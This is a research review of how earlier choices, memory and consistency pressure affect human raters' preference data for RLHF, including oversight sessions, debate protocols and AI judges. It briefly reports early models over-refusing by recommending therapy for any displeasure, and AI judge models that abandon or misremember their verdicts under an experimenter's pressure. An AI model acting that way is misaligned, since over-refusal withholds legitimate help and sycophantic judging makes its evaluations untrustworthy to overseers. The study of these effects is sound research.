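Raters may also remember a repeated item and give the same label on purpose. Of the two people who labelled passages from research papers, one kept the original label in 61 of 80 hidden repeats and the other in 67. If they recognised some of the passages, their judgements may be less stable than those figures suggest.

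## Do earlier choices shape later preference comparisons?

Developers train reward models mostly on preference comparisons, but there is less evidence of order effects in comparisons than in labels. No published experiment seems to have randomly varied one comparison between AI responses and measured whether that changed human raters' next choice. Mathur et al. and Beck et al. studied labels and scores, and Broukhim et al. looked for drift in average ratings, not for the effect of one comparison on the next.

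Existing datasets are little help in answering this question. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* points out that they usually omit what a rater saw earlier, how long the rater had been working and whether there were breaks. Many also do not reliably identify the rater, so nobody outside the company that collected the data can reconstruct the order of one person's comparisons.

### When the same trade-off comes back

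Suppose a rater compares two replies to a question about sleeping pills, one that answers directly and one that urges the user to see a doctor. A few prompts later, the rater faces a similar choice about fasting, and then another about exercising with a bad back. If they chose the cautious reply the first time, they may feel that choosing a direct one now would be arbitrary.

This is an inference from surveys, where people who had just refused something to one party often refused it to another. The effect might not go in the same direction here. Many of the reliable raters in Mathur and colleagues' data tended to alternate between yes and no, and a rater who has picked four cautious replies in a row may feel that a direct one is due. A run of cautious choices is also not evidence of consistency pressure, because the rater may prefer caution or be following written instructions to favour it.

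The effect of an opening question can last longer if raters repeat their first choice rather than their most recent one. Suppose, as an invented example, that 60% of raters would choose the cautious reply in each ordinary comparison if they judged it alone, but half the time they repeat their previous choice instead. If the session opens with a question about overdoses, where 95% choose caution, the share choosing caution in the next three comparisons is 78%, 69% and 64%, so the effect soon fades. If raters instead repeat their first choice half the time, as they might after turning it into a rule, the share stays at 78%. If the opening question is an ordinary one, the share is 60% throughout under either habit, so the average looks normal even though the choices are far from independent.

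Some evidence suggests that raters do not hold firmly to their earlier answers. Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for AI responses, for cases where the same person had scored nearly identical exchanges more than once. The two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in 136 of 683 such pairs (20%). One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found only 68% agreement when raters repeated comparisons after three days.

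If people remembered their earlier answers and felt strongly bound by them, they would contradict themselves less often than this. These results suggest that raters do not often match a particular answer from memory, at least after some time has passed. But a rater can forget every individual score and still remember having decided that shorter replies are better. Repeated items are a poor test of that kind of consistency, because following a remembered rule and having a stable preference would both make the repeated answers agree.

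Earlier work could also affect later comparisons even if raters have no wish to be consistent. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* hypothesizes, without data, that people who switch between labelling disturbing content and comparing responses may carry strain from the first task into the second. The strain might make them favour warmer replies, for example, whatever they had chosen before. The paper also notes that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, with much less about people who compare responses.

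### Rankings cannot contradict themselves

When a rater ranks several responses to one prompt, the format makes the recorded choices consistent. If the rater puts A above B and B above C, the developer's program also records that A beat C, even if the rater never compared those two directly.

Raters can contradict themselves when they compare responses in separate pairs instead of ranking them. Three responses make three pairs, with eight possible combinations of winners. Six of these correspond to a ranking, and the other two are circular, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. A rater who chose by tossing a coin would produce a circle a quarter of the time, which would be a useful warning to the developer. If the same rater ranked the responses at random, the ranking would contain no circle, so the developer would get no such warning.

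Even a careful rater can have circular preferences. Suppose that, from best to worst, three responses rank ABC for accuracy, BCA for tone and CAB for brevity. A rater who picks whichever response is better on two of the three qualities will choose A over B, B over C and C over A. RLHF Book's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies Lambert's textbook, lists such circularity among the known problems with preferences, especially when the choice is complex. A rater who has to rank the responses must break the circle somewhere, and the data do not show where or why.

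The Bradley–Terry model could not represent the circle of preferences anyway, since if each of three scores is higher than the next, the last cannot also be higher than the first. But it would give the three responses similar scores if fitted to separate comparisons, while a single ranking would push the scores apart.

Rankings also spread a mistake across several pairs. If a rater who is ranking nine responses misreads the best one and puts it last, eight of the 36 pairs are wrong. With separate comparisons, the rater would have had eight chances to read it properly.

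None of this requires psychological pressure, because it follows from the arithmetic of rankings. Ranking may also create consistency pressure, but nobody seems to have measured this directly in AI feedback. For example, a rater who has put a cautious response at the top might use it as the standard for the rest. Kaufmann and colleagues mention research on similar influences in recommender systems, including anchoring, an item's position in a sequence and the difficulty of choosing among too many options. But a rater who can see all the responses together can also go back and move one, while a comparison from ten minutes ago usually can't be revised. Some of the consistency in a ranking may therefore come from better judgement.

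### Explaining a choice

Some developers ask raters to explain their choices. Strandberg and colleagues' experiment on political attitudes suggests that this could matter, because people who argued for an answer they had not given moved further towards it. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) applied the choice blindness method to comparisons of AI responses.

Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person compared 20 pairs of responses from a public Anthropic dataset and picked the better one in each pair. After ten of the comparisons, Wu asked participants to justify their choice on a new page, which normally showed only the response they had picked. In four of those ten cases, the page instead showed the response they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." The switch came less than a second after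 the choice, and the page did not show whether the response had been A or B.

Raters objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%). In the other cases, they wrote a justification as asked. One rater had chosen a reply explaining that the name "morning star" for Lucifer came from the planet Venus. After the swap, the page displayed the other reply, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the rater praised it as specific and accurate.

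That example is not typical. Wu had AI models sort the justifications by which response they described, and the results were then checked by hand.

| What the justification did | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Said that the displayed response was not the chosen one | 18 | 9.0% |
| Described the response that the rater had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Described the displayed response | 42 | 21.0% |
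| Was too vague to match to either | 71 | 35.5% |

Raters clearly defended the wrong response in only about a fifth of the swaps. More often, they gave reasons that fitted their original choice. Wu interprets these reasons as a sign of implicit memory. A simpler possibility is that some raters already knew what they wanted to write and hardly looked at the page. Vague answers such as "Good response. I like it" could come from people who had forgotten their choice, noticed the swap, or wanted to finish quickly.

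Eleven raters objected to at least one swap. Nine more noticed but kept quiet during the task, then described the manipulation in a questionnaire at the end. Paid participants may hesitate to tell a researcher that the website has made a mistake. Under the strict coding rule, a rater who criticised the displayed response without saying it was the wrong one also counted as not having noticed. Some swaps may have been hard to see, since the selection rule only required the two responses to differ in slightly more than a tenth of their text.

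### What missed swaps mean for ordinary feedback

Wu concludes that the preferences used in RLHF depend on how developers ask for them, in ways that neither raters nor the usual checks can detect. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because ordinary feedback systems do not swap people's choices. The website had also recorded each rater's real choice before showing the false page, so a rater who failed to object had not given a wrong label.

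Wu argues that it doesn't matter whether raters missed a swap or noticed it and said nothing, because the system would receive the same corrupted label either way. That would be true if a fault had changed the label and the developer was relying on raters to catch it. Wu mentions one such fault, a scoring error in the widely used UltraFeedback dataset that went unnoticed for months and affected the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. The experiment is good evidence that asking raters for reasons is a poor way to catch such errors, but it doesn't show how often they occur.

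The experiment also does not measure how many ordinary labels are wrong. Wu reports that participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, and suggests that many labels may be unstable. But those labels came from other people, and two people with steady preferences can disagree about which reply is better. Measuring instability would require asking the same people about the same pairs again, which the paper leaves to future work.

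The missed swaps do show that many raters remembered their choice poorly or did not care about it enough to object. Either is a reason to expect less consistency pressure, because people cannot deliberately match a choice they have forgotten and have little reason to defend one they did not care about. The political surveys may have produced stronger effects partly because respondents already had opinions about Communists, or at least remembered the answer they had just given.

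There are two reasons not to rely on this too much. First, Johansson and colleagues' experiments with faces suggest that people can follow a choice they wrongly believe they made, so poor memory might change the direction of the pressure without removing it. Second, the 69 justifications that fitted the original choice suggest that raters often remember their reasons even when they do not object to a swap. Those reasons, rather than the choice itself, may carry over to the next comparison. For example, a rater who has just written that a reply was good because it gave clear steps may look for clear steps in the next pair.

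Wu's experiment did not test whether earlier choices affect later ones. Each person saw 20 different pairs, and the paper gives no results on whether accepting a swap changed later choices. For AI feedback, researchers have measured how often people justify a response they did not choose, but any effect of writing that justification on the next comparison is still inferred from research on other subjects. Wu also tested AI judges and trained reward models on deliberately altered labels, but neither test shows how one human choice affects another.

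### Teaching raters a rule

If raters can pick up a rule early in a session and keep applying it, they should also be able to learn one from the developer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tested this with a game in which a vehicle drives across a grid. Each move subtracts at least one point, a coin adds one, reaching the destination adds 50 and hitting a sheep subtracts 50. People learned these values, then compared pairs of short paths and chose the better one in each.

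The researchers compared two rules for choosing between paths. The partial return rule picks the path that has earned more points so far, and the regret rule picks the one that gives up less compared with the best possible play. Suppose two paths each take three moves. One collects a coin and ends up further from the destination, for a total of −2. The other goes straight towards the destination, for a total of −3. Partial return favours the first path and regret favours the second.

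The researchers tried to move people towards one rule or the other in three ways. They displayed the relevant totals beside each path, taught people to calculate and use them, or changed only the question. For the last of these, they replaced "Which path do you prefer?" by asking some people which path had better immediate outcomes and others which path reflected better decision-making. The table gives the percentage of choices that agreed with each rule.

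| Method | Rule | Without influence | With influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the totals | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Display the totals | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Teach the rule | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Teach the rule | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Teach the rule, then change the game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Teach the rule, then change the game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
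| Change the question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Change the question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Displaying the totals had a large effect, although nobody told people to use them. A developer would find it hard to display them when collecting real feedback, because the totals depend on values that the developer is trying to learn. Changing the question moved choices about 10 points towards partial return but did not move them towards regret, which people already tended to follow. A further experiment with questions about a less predictable version of the game also produced no significant shift towards the intended rule.

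The most relevant result for carryover comes from the experiment in which people learned a rule in the driving game and then compared paths in a new game about a spaceship. Those who had learned partial return applied it in 86% of their choices, compared with 60% for people who had not learned it. They did so even though many doubted the rule. When asked how often they agreed that the path with more points so far was better, they answered 4.8 on average, on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (always). People who had learned regret agreed with their rule more, at 6.6, but followed it no more often than the control group. They also found it harder to concentrate, and the researchers suspect that the calculations tired them.

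However, when the researchers taught partial return, they also changed the question on each comparison to ask which path had the highest "score so far". Some people may simply have answered that question. To show that the rule itself carried over, the researchers would need to teach it and then ask everyone the same neutral question.

The groups were also small, with 39 to 43 people each when the totals were displayed but only nine or ten in the other experiments. The statistical tests treated each comparison as independent, although every person made about 50, so the results are less certain than they look. In the first teaching experiment, the researchers excluded 19 of 49 people for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention. Nine were in the control group, nine in the partial return group and only one in the regret group, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than what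 they had learned.

These experiments used paths with known point values. Raters who compare chatbot replies have no totals to calculate, and a rule such as "prefer the safer answer" leaves much more room for judgement. Still, the experiments show that people's choices can come to match a rule much more closely while their own opinions stay divided, so consistent choices do not prove that raters share the view behind them.

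### When people know they are training an AI

Raters also know what their choices are for, which can change what they choose. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) studied this in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything.

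In the first experiment, 213 people responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. The researchers told about half that their responses would train an AI they would meet in a later session. This group rejected more of the unfair offers, those of $3 or less, and so gave up money. The groups did not differ on fairer offers. In a second experiment, people also rejected more unfair offers when only others would meet the AI, so they were not just trying to get better offers for themselves.

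Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, then tested whether the change lasted. They ran five experiments with roughly 200 to 300 people each, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an article from their university, WashU. Some participants returned to play again after the researchers told them their responses would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one before still behaved differently from those who had not.

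This is the clearest evidence in this area that earlier choices, or the reason for making them, can affect later choices after the reason no longer applies. The researchers call this effect a habit. It could also be consistency pressure, if people remembered rejecting low offers and did not want to give in later. Another possibility is that thinking about what an AI should learn changed people's idea of a fair offer. The comparison does not separate these explanations, because the groups differed both in what they had been told and in what they had then chosen.

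People do not seem to work out a careful strategy when they train an AI. In experiments reported in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), participants trained an AI that would later respond to proposals. Some would make those proposals themselves, so they could earn more by accepting low offers during training and teaching the AI to do the same. These participants still rejected unfair offers, which the researchers take as a sign that they were relying on intuition.

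Treiman and colleagues describe such changes as biases that people pass on to AI. In preference comparisons, whether they count as biases depends on what the developer wants to know. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* asked people to choose the answer they would prefer to receive. A rater who picks a cautious reply because they think chatbots should be careful has answered a different question, though a developer who wants to know how an AI should treat everyone may prefer that answer. Problems arise when one dataset mixes answers to both questions, or when a rater moves from a safety project to one about personal taste and keeps choosing what they think chatbots should say.

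Raters who think of themselves as teachers may also try harder to be consistent, since a pupil learns little from contradictory examples. No one appears to have tested this. The effect would be easy to confuse with that of instructions, which often tell raters in advance what counts as a good response. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* that because of these instructions, RLHF is partly survey research, which is meant to find out what people think, and partly content moderation, in which people apply a policy that someone else has written.

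A long run of cautious choices is a problem in a survey if the first choice in the session led to the rest, but it is the intended result when raters apply a moderation policy that calls for caution. D'Alonzo and colleagues examined OpenAI's public documents from 2017 onwards and found that outsiders cannot properly evaluate the results because developers disclose too little about how they select and instruct raters. Without the instructions, someone who finds such a run in a dataset cannot tell whether the rater was following a policy, a personal preference or an earlier choice.

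## What happens when a person oversees an AI system over many turns?

Raters can judge separate comparisons in any order, so a developer worried about order effects can shuffle them. In an oversight session, a rater judges or corrects an AI system over several turns. The developer cannot shuffle these turns, because the reply the rater chooses affects what the rater and the system write next.

Sessions differ from questionnaires in two other ways. A survey respondent has to remember an earlier answer, but in a chat the chosen reply usually stays on the screen. The system also takes that reply as input for the next one, which may build on it or refer to it, whereas a questionnaire doesn't respond to the person filling it in.

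### How one choice limits the next

Suppose a rater tells a chatbot that they have slept badly for weeks and asks about sleeping pills. One reply compares common pills, and the other recommends seeing a doctor first. The rater finds both acceptable but slightly prefers the second. They then mention an appointment on Friday, and the chatbot offers either a list of questions for the doctor or a sleep diary template. The rater picks the template. At the third turn, they choose between two ways of filling in the diary.

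All three chosen replies are cautious, but only the first choice was between a cautious reply and a direct one. Someone who read only the chosen replies could easily and wrongly conclude that the rater had preferred caution three times.

If the rater's messages were fixed and the system always offered two replies, three turns would allow seven possible comparisons: one at the first turn, two at the second and four at the third. Each rater would make only three of them, because the first choice rules out three of the six later comparisons and the second rules out one more.

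A small order effect at the first turn can therefore change much of the data. Suppose 30 of 100 raters would choose the reply about pills. Their next two turns produce 60 comparisons that follow a direct answer. If an earlier task makes ten of these raters choose the reply about the doctor instead, that number falls to 40, a third fewer.

The later labels may still be accurate, since the diary may be the better reply once the chatbot has recommended a doctor. The reward model also takes the conversation so far as input, so it can learn that preference in context. But it has no data about the conversations that nobody continued.

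Consistency pressure could add to this, but it is hard to recognise in a conversation. A third reply that recommended pills would contradict the chatbot's earlier advice, and a rater could reasonably mark it down for that. But the rater also chose that earlier advice, so the same low rating could come from a wish to stand by their own choice.

### How published datasets handle the first choice

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a procedure like the one in the example. Crowdworkers saw two replies at each turn and chose one to continue from, which produced about four comparisons per conversation. They chose the more helpful reply in the helpfulness task and the more harmful one in the red-teaming task, where they were trying to provoke harmful behaviour.

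The helpful conversations therefore tended to improve from turn to turn, while the red-teaming conversations got worse. Bai and colleagues wanted workers to explore bad behaviour thoroughly, but came to believe this choice had made training harder. After the first turn, the red-teaming data contained no examples of a sophisticated response to a harmful request, such as explaining the problem and trying to talk the person out of it. Many early versions of the model overreacted to anything sensitive, for example by recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

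The drift came from the instructions, so it is not evidence of consistency pressure. It is one explanation for the exaggerated responses, and another is that refusing is easier to learn than being helpful. Bai and colleagues partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and recommended that others have raters choose the better reply at each turn.

Bai and colleagues left comparisons out of their dataset when the worker had expressed the weakest possible preference. But the worker still had to pick a reply to continue the conversation from, so an almost arbitrary choice could be missing from the dataset and still affect every later comparison.

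Their preference model (another name for a reward model) predicted workers' choices somewhat better at the first turn than at later turns, where its accuracy was nearly constant. This suggests that choices did not become steadily noisier as conversations went on. It doesn't show that the choices were independent of each other, because a rater who keeps making the same kind of choice is easy to predict.

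PRISM, the dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues searched for repeated exchanges, limits later comparisons more strictly. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, explain that participants first rated replies from up to four models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation then continued with only the highest-rated model. At every later turn, participants rated two replies from that model, which differed only because it generates text partly at random. These replies were more alike than those from different models, and their scores were closer together.

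A participant who narrowly preferred one model at the first turn never found out whether another would have handled a follow-up question better. Conversations averaged 3.4 turns, so this affected a large part of the data. The researchers recorded each slider position as a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number from participants as a precaution against dependence between ratings.

PRISM also contains a possible natural experiment. When two models tied for the highest score, the interface randomly selected which one continued the conversation. Researchers could compare what happened next in those conversations, because the participant's preference did not determine the selection. But exact ties may be too rare to show much.

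### Continuing every conversation

A follow-up study avoided locking people into their first choice. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited back 530 PRISM participants to compare four models without knowing which was which. Participants wrote an opening prompt, saw a reply from each model and picked their favourite. They then continued all four conversations side by side for at least two minutes before ranking and rating the models. Each person did this four times, on different kinds of topic.

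The first choices and the final rankings favoured the same models. A model fine-tuned on each participant's earlier feedback won 31.8% of first choices, compared with the 25% expected by chance. A model given a description of the participant in its prompt won 17.7%. The fine-tuned model was also ahead after the full conversations. On average, the first reply was a good guide to which model people would prefer, although individuals may have changed their minds.

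This design lets people see what they would have missed, but does not stop them from ranking their first choice highest just to be consistent. To test for that, the researchers could have asked only a random half of participants to pick a favourite at the start. The final ratings provide some evidence against strong consistency pressure. When the researchers converted each person's ratings into a ranking, the top model matched the one the person had explicitly ranked first in only 68.8% of trials.

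Kirk and colleagues also measured how the person and the system affected each other. An AI grader scored every message from 1 to 10 for sycophancy, meaning flattery and excessive agreement. After accounting for each side's own previous score, the researchers found that each extra point in the user's score predicted an extra 0.15 points in the system's next score, and each extra point in the system's score predicted an extra 0.06 points in the user's next score.

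These effects are small, and because the researchers did not experimentally vary anyone's sycophancy, something else in the conversation could have raised both scores. But the effects fit the idea that a person and a system can gradually reinforce each other's agreement. If so, a rater who likes a reply at the fifth turn may be judging behaviour that their own earlier messages encouraged.

### Answering before or after an AI suggestion

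In some sessions, a person judges with the help of an AI suggestion. Someone who sees the suggestion first may anchor on it, while someone who answers first forms an independent opinion but may then defend it against good advice.

In many experiments, people answer before seeing advice so that researchers can measure its influence. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for example, participants read a profile of a person, made a yes/no prediction and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw an AI prediction with an explanation, and gave a final prediction and confidence rating.

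*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) names the possible outcomes when the person and the AI disagree and one of them is right:

| First answer | AI advice | Person keeps the first answer | Person switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct AI reliance |

Entrenchment is harmful when it leads to incorrect self-reliance, and anchoring is harmful when it leads to over-reliance. Which harm is greater depends on how accurate the AI is. Suppose a person answers 1,000 yes/no questions and gets 700 right, and the AI's mistakes are unrelated to the person's. The table shows how many final answers would be right if the person switched to the AI's answer in half or a quarter of their disagreements, regardless of who was right.

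| AI accuracy | Switches in half of disagreements | Switches in a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 750 | 725 |
| 60% | 650 | 675 |

If answering first makes people less willing to switch, they get 25 fewer answers right with the better AI and 25 more right with the worse one. A person who could tell when the AI was right would do better than either AI.

*Who Goes First?* (2022) compared the two orders in an experiment on diagnosing X-rays. Participants saw the AI's findings either immediately (one-step) or after making a provisional diagnosis (two-step). They agreed with the AI more in the one-step version (p = 0.04). When the AI flagged a finding, they reported it 71% of the time in the one-step version and 65% in the two-step version, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

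The AI flagged a finding only when its confidence reached 0.6, and the researchers also used this cutoff to measure the flag's effect. Findings just above and just below the cutoff should look much the same on the X-ray, so a sudden jump there in how often people report them probably comes from the flag itself. The jump was substantially larger in the one-step version.

The researchers attribute this to anchoring. But entrenchment would also produce lower agreement in the two-step version, because people who have recorded a diagnosis may not want to change it. A third group could help separate the two explanations if it studied the X-ray for as long as the two-step group but recorded no diagnosis before seeing the AI's findings. Agreement with the AI also doesn't show whose diagnosis was correct.

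Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied whether early experience with an AI's suggestions affects later judgements. They had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The figures were attributed to an AI, but the researchers had prepared them themselves. The first three figures each person saw were either all right or all wrong. Everyone then checked the same seven figures, four of which were wrong.

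The first three suggestions made no meaningful difference to how people handled the other seven. Beck and colleagues suggest that people either already had firm opinions about AI or judged each table on its own. Some people may also have missed the early mistakes. Across the task, people caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits but only 31% of those that required understanding the rules for the figures.

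People's general attitudes to AI mattered more. More sceptical people missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct suggestions. The experiment does not show whether answering before seeing the AI's figure would have helped, because everyone saw the figure first.

*Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) also found no sign that people come to trust suggestions more over time. The share of suggested labels that students accepted went from 73% to 72% in one group and from 68% to 69% in another. The researchers concluded that the students remained critical, but the rates could also have been stable because the students anchored on the suggestions from the beginning.

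Anchoring may be stronger when there is no clear right answer. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that crowdworkers anchored on AI suggestions in a deliberately ambiguous labelling task, and left open whether experts would do the same.

For preference comparisons, the case for having people answer before seeing the AI's suggestion is stronger than the X-ray results alone suggest. A developer who asks which of two acceptable replies a person prefers wants that person's opinion, and a label copied from an AI adds nothing the AI couldn't have supplied. Answering first also records the person's initial opinion, so the developer can see when someone refused to change it after seeing the suggestion. If the suggestion comes first, the developer can't tell an anchored label from an independent one.

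### Judging a debate round by round

When raters cannot check an answer themselves, two AI systems can argue for different answers while a person judges. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used human debaters to stand in for future AI systems. The debaters argued over questions about science fiction stories that the judges could not read, and they could show the judges only short quotations from the stories.

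Judges gave a probability for each answer before the debate and again in every round. The debaters could see these probabilities, so a judge could signal to them which side needed a better argument. Judges also wrote comments and decided when to end the debate.

The scoring rule discouraged judges from sticking to an earlier figure. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the final probability they gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each additional round. Suppose a judge once gave an answer 80% but now thinks both answers equally likely. Before the deduction for rounds, reporting 50% scores −1 whichever answer is right. Repeating 80% scores −0.32 if that answer is right and −2.32 if it is wrong, or −1.32 on average. Judges received hourly pay whatever their score, but competed on a leaderboard.

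Judges were right in 84% of debates. In a comparison condition called consultancy, a single adviser argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half, and judges were right 74% of the time. When the researchers used GPT-4 in place of human debaters and advisers, they found no difference between the two formats.

In 33% of the mistakes in human debates, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after switching to a different answer, so no one could challenge the judge's latest reasoning. This pattern fits Hogarth and Einhorn's observation that judging after every piece of evidence can give the latest piece more influence. However, the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often judges stopped this early and were right.

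These debates are also a weak test of consistency pressure. The stories were unfamiliar, and in 91% of debates the judge's opening probability was between 45% and 55%, so judges had hardly any opinion to defend. Every judge gave a probability in every round, so the experiment cannot show whether doing so changed the final verdict. Testing that would require some judges to give a probability only at the end.

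*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people who were more likely to have opinions already. Judges stated their confidence before and after a debate or a consultancy. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth. A perfect score is 0, and always saying 50% gives 0.25.

| Format | Before | After |
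|---|---|---|
| Debate | 0.272 | 0.231 |
| Consultancy | 0.266 | 0.335 |

Judges' confidence became more accurate after a debate and less accurate after hearing a single adviser, after which many were overconfident. Stating an opinion first therefore neither stopped people from changing their minds nor protected them from bad advice. Earlier beliefs still mattered, as the accuracy advantage of debate over a single adviser was about 15 percentage points for people with mainstream beliefs, more than three times as large as for sceptics.

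Letting judges take part in the discussion may matter less than the format. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) used 21 human judges and found no significant differences between static and interactive sessions. The researchers selected these judges partly for the quality of their explanations, so ordinary raters might be easier to lead.

### Do AI judges avoid the problem?

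Developers often use AI judges in place of human raters. An AI judge doesn't get tired, and a developer can start a new session for each comparison so that nothing carries over from the last one. If a session covers several comparisons, though, the judge's earlier answers are part of the text it reads.

Wu found that human participants rarely objected when a page showed the wrong reply as their choice, and also ran a related test on fifteen AI models. Each model chose the better response in each of 200 pairs and gave its reasons. In the next message, the experimenter either calmly told the model that it had preferred the other response, correctly stated its choice but urged it to reconsider, or correctly stated its choice without pressure.

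Nine of the fifteen models almost always corrected the calm misstatement, accepting it in at most 1.5% of trials. The other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0% of trials. In an earlier pilot, DeepSeek-V3 once praised a response for refocusing on practical steps. When the experimenter then told the model that it had preferred the other response, the model accepted this and criticised the response it had actually chosen as a confusing tangent.

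Pressure had a much larger effect. When the experimenter said that the other response was much better and that the model should reconsider, the median acceptance rate was 91.4%. This figure covers thirteen of the fifteen models, because a coding error combined the pressure with a misstatement in the tests of the other two.

Most of these models could therefore report their earlier choice correctly but gave it up when the experimenter disagreed. This is nearly the opposite of consistency pressure. Changing an answer isn't always a mistake, since either response might be acceptable and the experimenter might be right. But the experimenter gave no argument, so a verdict that changes this easily reflects the last message more than the two responses.

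The models rarely accepted misstatements, but this result is not directly comparable with the human one, because the models could still read their first answers and reasons, while the human participants saw only a page with one response. To find out how much the written reasons helped, Wu repeated the test with first answers that contained only the choice.

Without their own written reasons to refer to, four models accepted significantly more misstatements. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still caught nearly all the misstatements, and one accepted fewer than before. Wu concludes that some models had been comparing the misstatement with their written reasons, while others could go back to the original responses.

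The text still included the original choice without the reasons for it, so even the models that failed had the information they needed to correct the experimenter. They may have treated the message mainly as a request to explain why the named response was better, and that request is easier to follow when there are no earlier reasons to contradict. The fifteen models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

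AI judges can also be swayed by list order in a way that people mostly aren't. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each PRISM-X participant, based on that person's profile. When GPT-4o held its own conversations with the four models and then ranked them, it ranked the first-listed model top in 44.9% of trials and the last-listed model top in 7.2%. Human participants ranked the model in each position top between 23.2% and 28.6% of the time, much closer to the 25% expected if order had no effect.

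The simulated participants ranked the four models in the same overall order as the real participants, but they picked the same favourite as the person they were imitating in only 32.3% of trials, compared with 25% expected by chance. The system's next reply also tended to be more flattering after a human user became more flattering, but less flattering after a simulated user did.

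## How can a stable preference be told from an answer given to stay consistent?

A common way to check a rater's work is to show them some items twice to see whether they give the same labels. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) calls this the test–retest strategy. The strategy measures only stability, which means that one person gives the same label again. Following the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff, the paper distinguishes stability from reproducibility (different people give the same label) and accuracy (labels match a known standard).

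A rater who remembers their first label, or follows a rule to avoid contradicting themselves, can score as well on reliability as one with a steady preference. This matters because people often treat stability as a sign of quality. For example, the software described in *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (2025) combines each rater's agreement with themselves and with other raters into a single reliability score.

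### Repeating an item after minutes or weeks

The time between a rater's two labels of the same item affects how much their agreement depends on memory. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, searched more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported how often raters agreed with themselves. Fifteen did not make the interval clear, and most of the others repeated items within the same session. Two of the papers compared different intervals, one from minutes to days and the other from a week to a month, and both found that agreement fell as the interval grew. Fading memory and real changes of mind could each explain this.

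Remembering earlier answers can make a rater seem more reliable than they are. Suppose a rater judges each pair of responses twice and picks the one they prefer only 80% of the time, because their attention wanders. If the two choices are independent, they match in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases. If the rater remembers half of the pairs and repeats those choices, the match rate rises to 84%. A developer who ignored memory would then conclude that the rater picks the preferred response 91% of the time.

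The example also shows that moderate agreement is compatible with real preferences. This rater would reach the 68% agreement reported in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* without any memory. In that paper, agreement was 74% when the original preference was "much better" and 59% when it was "slightly better", but the groups had only 46 and 29 comparisons, so the difference could be due to chance.

Abercrombie and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which sixteen people labelled 50 texts for each of four tasks, then labelled them all again two weeks later. In two of the tasks, they judged whether a text was offensive and whether its sentiment was positive, negative or objective. In the other two, they judged whether one sentence follows from another (entailment) and whether a word such as "it" refers to anything (anaphora).

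| Task | Same rater, two weeks apart | Different raters |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| Sentiment | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| Entailment | 72.6% | 58.6% |
| Anaphora | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| Overall | 74.2% | 66.7% |

People changed about a quarter of their labels, even on tasks that researchers usually consider objective. The rate for ordinary items is probably lower, because the researchers chose texts on which earlier raters had disagreed. The tasks are also hard to compare, because two had three possible labels and the other two had only two, and agreement by chance is more likely with two labels.

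The researchers hoped to use the two kinds of agreement to explain why raters disagree. If raters agree with themselves but not with each other, they may hold different but steady views. If they agree neither with themselves nor with each other, the item may be ambiguous or the work careless. To test this, two researchers classified the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. They often disagreed about the classifications, and their final ones did not predict either kind of agreement. Even if the scheme had worked, researchers using it could have mistaken consistency pressure for a steady view, because raters who each stick to a different rule also agree with themselves but not with each other.

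People may also change their answers because they have learned. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, 25 people labelled 30 texts each for techniques of social influence, labelled about 174 others, and then labelled the first 30 again. On average, they kept only 65% of their original technique labels. An AI model given 30 examples with the later labels scored slightly higher than one given the earlier labels (0.536 versus 0.521 on a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1). However, the same people had produced the test labels between the two rounds, after a session to clear up misunderstandings, so the later labels may have matched the test better only because they reflected the same understanding of the task.

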